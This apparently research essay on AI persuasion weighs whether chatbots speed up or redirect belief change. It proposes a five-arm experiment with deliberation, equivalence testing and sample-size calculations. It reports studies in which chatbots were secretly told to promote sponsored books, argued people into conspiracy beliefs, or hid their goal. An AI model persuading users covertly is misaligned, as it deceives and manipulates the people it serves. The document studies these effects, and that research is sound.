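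No published experiment seems to have run this test cleanly on beliefs, though one may exist in such a busy field. Two came close. In the two-sided conspiracy experiments, also described in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), misled participants rated their belief again only after a correction that combined disclosure with rebuttal. Smith and colleagues revealed the AI's hidden goal at the end and asked people to rate its advice again, but didn't ask them to rate the belief the AI had been trying to change.

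The nearest equivalent is a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of ebooks choose one to receive. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". When people used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot told to promote them. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, the chatbot must have led many people to a book they would not otherwise have picked.

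Participants could then keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, participants made the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people a chatbot had actively persuaded, and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search engine. So most people who had chosen to keep their book chose to keep it again.

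People seem to have been happy to stand by this redirection, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the alternative to the chatbot's book was a dollar rather than another book. Someone could think the book was worth more than a dollar and still wish they had chosen a different one. People can also be content with a novel they picked for a poor reason, because they lose little if it disappoints them, but they may be less forgiving about a vote or a medical decision.

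A version for beliefs would have its own problems, because some people would keep their new view to seem consistent, and others would drop a good one out of resentment at being tricked. Giving a similar disclosure to people whose AI had made a fair and accurate case would show how often people drop a view out of resentment alone.

### Belief after every message

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show which part of it changed someone's mind. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuasionTrace, a platform that asks people for their belief after every message from the AI. In the main version, GPT-5 argued against the participant's starting position for four turns, on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid".

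The researchers sorted 84 of these belief paths into two groups. The 44 people in one group hardly moved, changing by an average of 0.04 on a normalised scale. The 40 in the other moved by an average of 0.44, mostly early on, then drifted partly back before the conversation ended. The overall average of about 0.23 describes neither group well. The sorting method always produces as many groups as researchers ask for, so people may form a continuum instead. Even so, measuring beliefs only before and after the conversation would have missed the early jump and partial return.

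The timing of a change in belief can help explain it. If most of the change follows the first message or two, the claims in later messages can't have caused it. If people start to return to their original view while the AI is still arguing, they may already be having second thoughts about what persuaded them.

Moore and colleagues also rated each message for its use of logic, emotion and authority. The group that moved further had received more emotional appeals, while appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes. The AI chose its style during the conversation, so these patterns don't show what the styles caused. Being asked for a number after every message may make people think harder than usual. Researchers could check this by asking a random half of participants only before and after the conversation.

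The method could also make asking people afterwards a much more precise test. Suppose someone's belief jumps from 40 to 55 after a message with a striking but false statistic. Researchers could correct that one statistic at the end and see whether the person returns to 40 or has since found other reasons to stay at 55.

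## What would an experiment that could tell the two apart look like?

No published experiment seems to have everything needed to tell acceleration from redirection. Costello and colleagues followed conspiracy believers for two months but never had them deliberate. *America in One Room* had deliberation but no AI conversations, and Hewitt and colleagues compared AI users with different people who had deliberated years earlier. The proposed design below combines these elements. Nobody has run it, and its illustrative opinion figures are invented.

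### A combined design

Researchers would choose a policy on which opinion is likely to move over the next few months, such as the subject of a coming referendum, so that there is a change for an AI to speed up. They would recruit only people who agree to spend a weekend deliberating if selected, then randomly assign each person to one of five groups, or *arms*. Each group's activity would take the same amount of time.

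| Arm | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Discuss the policy with an AI that has no instructions to persuade | Measures the influence of ordinary AI use |
| Discuss it with an AI that argues for it | Checks, with the next arm, whether the experiment can detect redirection |
| Discuss it with an AI that argues against it | As above |
| Research it without AI | Shows where people's own research takes them |
| Chat with an AI about something unrelated | Shows where ordinary life takes them |

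Everyone rates the policy before the activity, right after it, and again one month and six months later. A random half of each arm then deliberates, with the same briefing, experts and schedule. All participants, including those who did not deliberate, then rate the policy once more.

The experiment would therefore measure two endpoints in the unrelated-chat arm: the beliefs of people who have only gone about their ordinary lives, and the beliefs of people who have also deliberated. The deliberation has to come after the earlier surveys because it would disturb the unaided changes in belief that they track. Since the effects of deliberation can also fade, another survey some months later would be useful.

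### What each explanation predicts

Suppose support for the policy starts at 40 in every arm. Each cell below gives the average in the neutral-AI arm, followed by the average in the unrelated-chat arm. The last column covers only the people who deliberated.

| What the AI did | Just after | 1 month | 6 months | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sped up a change that ordinary life would have brought | 50 / 40 | 50 / 43 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
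| Sped up a change that only deliberation would have brought | 50 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 50 |
| Redirected people, and deliberation did not undo it | 50 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 40 |
| Redirected people until they deliberated | 50 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 40 | 40 / 40 |
| Caused a fading shift | 50 / 40 | 43 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 50 |

The second, third and fourth rows are identical for six months, so no follow-up survey in that time could separate them. Deliberation separates them if the researchers check which arm moved. In the second row, the unrelated-chat arm rises to the AI users' level, while in the fourth, the AI users drop back. The second row also counts as redirection if the baseline is ordinary life, because people in that row would have stayed at 40.

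The two persuasive arms test whether the deliberation weekend erases whatever people believed before. If it does, all the arms would agree afterwards, even if an AI had redirected some of them for months. If the group that heard the case for the policy still differs from the group that heard the case against it, the weekend did not erase everything. Agreement between the neutral-AI arm and the unrelated-chat arm would then be much stronger evidence that the neutral AI did not redirect belief. If the two persuasive arms also agree, the researchers have to rely on the earlier surveys.

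Some patterns would remain ambiguous. Suppose both arms rise during deliberation, but the AI users finish at 55 and the others at 50. The AI may have pushed its users too far, or its users may have arrived knowing more and got further in the same weekend, in which case the others would have reached 55 with another day. Giving some groups a longer deliberation would help settle this. Similarly, a gap that shrinks from ten points to four could mean that the AI sped up some people and redirected others, or that it did some of both to everyone.

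### Showing that two groups agree

If AI conversation only speeds up learning, two groups should end up with the same beliefs, but an ordinary significance test can't establish that they did. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give the example of two small groups whose heart rates differed with a *p*-value of 0.28. The groups were too small to rule out a gap of more than three beats per minute, so it would be a mistake to conclude that heart rate "did not differ". This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

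An *equivalence test* presumes that the groups differ until the data show otherwise. The researchers first choose a *margin*, the largest gap they would treat as negligible. They then test whether the data make a true gap at least that large implausible, first in one direction and then in the other. If they can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they conclude that the groups are equivalent within the margin. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin.

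Suppose the equivalence margin is three points and the AI users finish 0.6 points above the comparison group. If the 90% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.3, it lies within the margin, so the groups count as equivalent. In a smaller experiment, the same gap might have an interval from −2.9 to 4.1. That result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin.

Tomek and colleagues point out that no universal rule fixes the margin, so researchers should justify theirs openly. They should also choose it before seeing the results. An immediate effect of ten points is typical in AI persuasion, so with a three-point margin, nearly a third of the effect could remain and the result would still count as convergence. The 1.9 points that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' long follow-up would fall inside even a two-point margin. Treating a remaining effect of that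 size as convergence may be acceptable in a study of how people learn, but perhaps not in one about a close vote.

### How many people would it take?

Lakens gives a formula for the number of people needed in each arm, and Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, describe how adjusting for people's starting answers reduces it. Combining the two gives

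*n* = 2*s*²(1 − *r*²)(1.645 + 1.282)² / *d*²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings, *d* is the margin and *r* is the correlation between people's first and last answers. The number 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate. The number 1.282 corresponds to 80% *power*, which here means an 80% chance of demonstrating agreement if the groups really do agree. With a standard deviation of 25 points, each arm needs about this many people:

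| Margin | No adjustment for starting answers | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,190 | 890 | 430 |
| 2 points | 2,680 | 2,010 | 960 |
| 1 point | 10,700 | 8,030 | 3,850 |

The last column may be optimistic. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50, with lower values at longer follow-ups. Political opinions may well be steadier than pain or fatigue, but this experiment includes a weekend designed to make people reconsider them.

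The formula also assumes that the true gap is exactly zero. If the AI users really finish one point away, each arm needs about 1,930 people instead of 1,190 to show that the gap is under three points. *The EORTC QLQ-F17 as a shortened version of the EORTC QLQ-C30*, a trial of a questionnaire for cancer patients, allowed for a true difference of two points. With a margin of five points and a standard deviation of 30, it needed 1,250 patients per group, about twice what the formula gives for a true difference of zero.

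Five arms make ten pairs, which again increases the number of people needed. With 430 people per arm, each pair has an 80% chance of passing the test if the arms truly do not differ, but the chance that all ten pass is only about 30%. Raising that to 80% would take about 720 people per arm. Naming one decisive comparison in advance would require fewer people, and the obvious choice is the neutral-AI arm against the unrelated-chat arm.

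### Discussion groups and dropout

As in the deliberative polls, the sample size has to allow for group members' influence on one another. Researchers multiply it by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is again the group size and *ρ* is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between groups. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* puts *ρ* at 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites. With groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, which raises the required sample from 430 people to about 620.

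*Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials* warns that ignoring such clustering usually makes estimates look more precise than they are. In an equivalence test, the confidence interval would then be too narrow, and researchers could report that two arms had converged when the data did not show it.

The researchers would also have to decide how to assign people to discussion groups. If each group mixes people from all five arms, someone who heard the AI's case for the policy can repeat it to the others. The arms might then end up with similar views because their members had persuaded one another. Keeping the arms in separate groups prevents this, but discussion will be more lopsided in a group where everyone has heard the same one-sided case. Separate groups still seem better, because mixing could create the agreement that the researchers would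 take as evidence of acceleration. Adding a few mixed groups would show how much the choice matters.

The researchers would also have to allow for dropout. Suppose 30% of participants left before the end, a slightly smaller share than the first 2024 conspiracy experiment had lost after only two months. To finish with 620 deliberators in each arm, the researchers would have to recruit about 8,900 people. About 3,100 of them would deliberate, roughly six times as many as at *America in One Room*.

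Flying that many people to one city for a weekend would be very expensive. The AI-assisted platform that ran 104 online groups in 2021 could probably handle the roughly 310 groups needed here. Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, show how to find the cheapest group size, which is

√[(cost of adding a group ÷ cost of adding a person) × (1 − *ρ*) / *ρ*].

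If a moderator costs as much as ten participants and *ρ* is 0.05, the best group size is about 14. If *ρ* is 0.10, it is nine or ten. Dropout also makes group sizes unequal, which reduces power a little further.

The researchers could save money by making the non-deliberating group in each arm smaller, since it doesn't need the extra 45%. This would cut recruitment by about 1,400. They could also decide in advance to pay for the deliberation only if the neutral-AI and unrelated-chat arms still differ after six months. If the two arms have converged by then, the earlier surveys show which one changed.

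### Every participant has a different conversation

Random assignment decides which chatbot someone talks to, but the person then helps write the conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are randomly assigned the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down, while the troll replies with an insult and it escalates. They are in the same arm but receive very different treatments because of traits that might also affect their opinions.

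Fresh and Shin define nine *estimands*, the exact quantities an experiment might estimate. They include the effects of assigning someone to a chatbot, of a single message, of a feature such as rudeness, and of a whole conversation. The usual experiment directly identifies only the effect of the assignment, or of the *policy*, their term for the rules by which the chatbot produces its replies. In the combined design, the neutral-AI arm would therefore measure the average effect of giving people this particular chatbot with these instructions, across all the conversations they then had with it.

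This limits what researchers can learn from the transcripts. Suppose people who asked the neutral AI about both sides ended up close to the deliberative endpoint, while people who asked only about the benefits ended up far from it. People who ask about both sides may be more open-minded, and might have ended up near that endpoint whatever the AI had told them. So this result wouldn't show that balanced conversations speed up learning and one-sided ones redirect people.

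Fresh and Shin suggest moving the random choice inside the conversation. For example, after a participant's third message, a computer could randomly decide whether the AI raises the strongest objection to that message. Comparing conversations with and without the objection would show the effect of raising it at that point, but not the effect of keeping the whole conversation balanced.

The same words can amount to different treatments depending on the conversation that precedes them. "I understand your concern about democratic institutions" may sound sincere after a respectful exchange but sarcastic after a string of dismissive replies. Randomly choosing the message doesn't remove this problem, but researchers can check whether the message's effect differs between friendly and hostile conversations.

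The researchers would also need a fixed version of the chatbot, with no memory carried over from one participant to the next. If the company updates it halfway through recruitment, or if it learns from earlier participants which arguments work, later participants get a different treatment.

### When the comparison group has chatbots too

Over six months, some people in the unrelated-chat arm will ask a chatbot about the policy on their own. This *contamination* can make redirection look like acceleration. Suppose an AI permanently moves everyone who discusses the policy with it from 40 to 50, and nobody would otherwise have moved. If 30% of the unrelated-chat arm discuss the policy with an AI by the sixth month, that arm's average rises to 43 and the gap shrinks from ten points to seven. The unrelated-chat arm appears to be catching up, although the AI redirected everyone who discussed the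 policy with it.

Removing those people from the analysis would not solve the problem, because they chose to ask and so are probably more interested in the policy than the people who remain. The arms would no longer be comparable. It would be better to pay a random part of each arm not to discuss the policy with an AI until the experiment ends. If the unrelated-chat arm catches up just as quickly among people who received this offer as among those who did not, private AI use is unlikely to be the reason. Some people will break the promise or read an AI-written summary at the top of a search page, so the researchers should also ask about AI use in every survey. But they should still compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they kept to it.

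Participants can also affect one another outside the deliberation. Fresh and Shin list the standard assumption that one person's outcome doesn't depend on which arm someone else is in. Two spouses who heard opposite cases from the AI and then argued about them would violate it. Recruiting one person per household from across the country makes such contact unlikely.

News is harder to control. A scandal reaches every arm, so the arms remain comparable, but everyone may learn the same thing from it, which could close a gap that would otherwise have lasted. Starting the experiment in waves a couple of months apart would help, because the scandal would then reach one wave just after the conversations and another wave four months after them. If the gap closed on the same date in every wave, the scandal would be the likely cause. If it closed after the same number of months in each wave, time would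 be the better explanation. Running the experiment on several unrelated policies would give similar protection but would cost more.

### Could simulated participants replace people?

Simulated participants are badly suited to testing whether a gap has closed, because they can show effects where people show none, even though an AI can play thousands of them in an afternoon with no dropout. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of AI models' results with those of 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

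Both the existence and the size of the gap matter here. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used a task where people rated the accuracy of political headlines. It found that AI stand-ins could reproduce the existence and direction of an effect, but not necessarily its size or how much it varied between groups.

Simulating participants can even undo the random assignment. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, imagine an AI playing a 30-year-old man who talks with one of two fitness coaches. The AI may start to play a serious athlete if the coach is technical, or someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. A real man would be the same person in both conversations. To test for this drift, the researchers asked simulated people about things the experiment should not change, such as their race, party, or whether they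 had already heard of a book. In most of the models, the answers differed between conditions, so the experiment was partly comparing different kinds of people. Adding details relevant to the topic to each character's description often reduced the drift, while general details such as income and region sometimes increased it.

Simulated people also respond to persuasion in strange ways. Moore and colleagues tested a crude persuader that only repeated one sentence saying a claim was true or false. In one case, an ordinary simulated person's belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet rose from 3% to 92%, even though the persuader kept saying the claim was false. GPT-5's arguments had left that belief almost unchanged. Across 27 claims, the crude persuader ranked first or second out of six against ordinary simulated people, ahead of several leading models.

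Moore and colleagues' own simulator does better. It keeps a network of related beliefs for each simulated person and updates them after every message. The crude persuader came last when tested on these simulated people. An AI judge rated how human-like the belief changes were on a 100-point scale, giving the simulator 81, real participants 80, and ordinary simulated people about 64. But the simulator was barely more accurate than the ordinary simulated people at reproducing the final beliefs of real people who had started with similar views.

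Deliberation is probably the hardest part to simulate, because each person reacts to what the others have just said. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 classic social experiments. The best score was 0.847 for predicting the direction of each effect, but only 0.453 when AI agents had to act out the experiments and produce the effects themselves. Results tended to be worse when the effect depended on a longer chain of causes.

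Simulated participants are still useful before the experiment starts. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to check whether people from different backgrounds are likely to interpret a question as the researchers intend. This could cheaply identify a badly worded policy question before 8,900 people answer it. Hullman and colleagues also describe *statistical calibration*, in which researchers collect answers from a human sample, measure the error in the AI's predictions, and use it to correct a larger set of predictions. If the predictions are good enough, this can give a more precise estimate for the same money. Researchers would still have to follow the human sample through the six months, because nobody can tell a model in advance what people will read and hear during that time.
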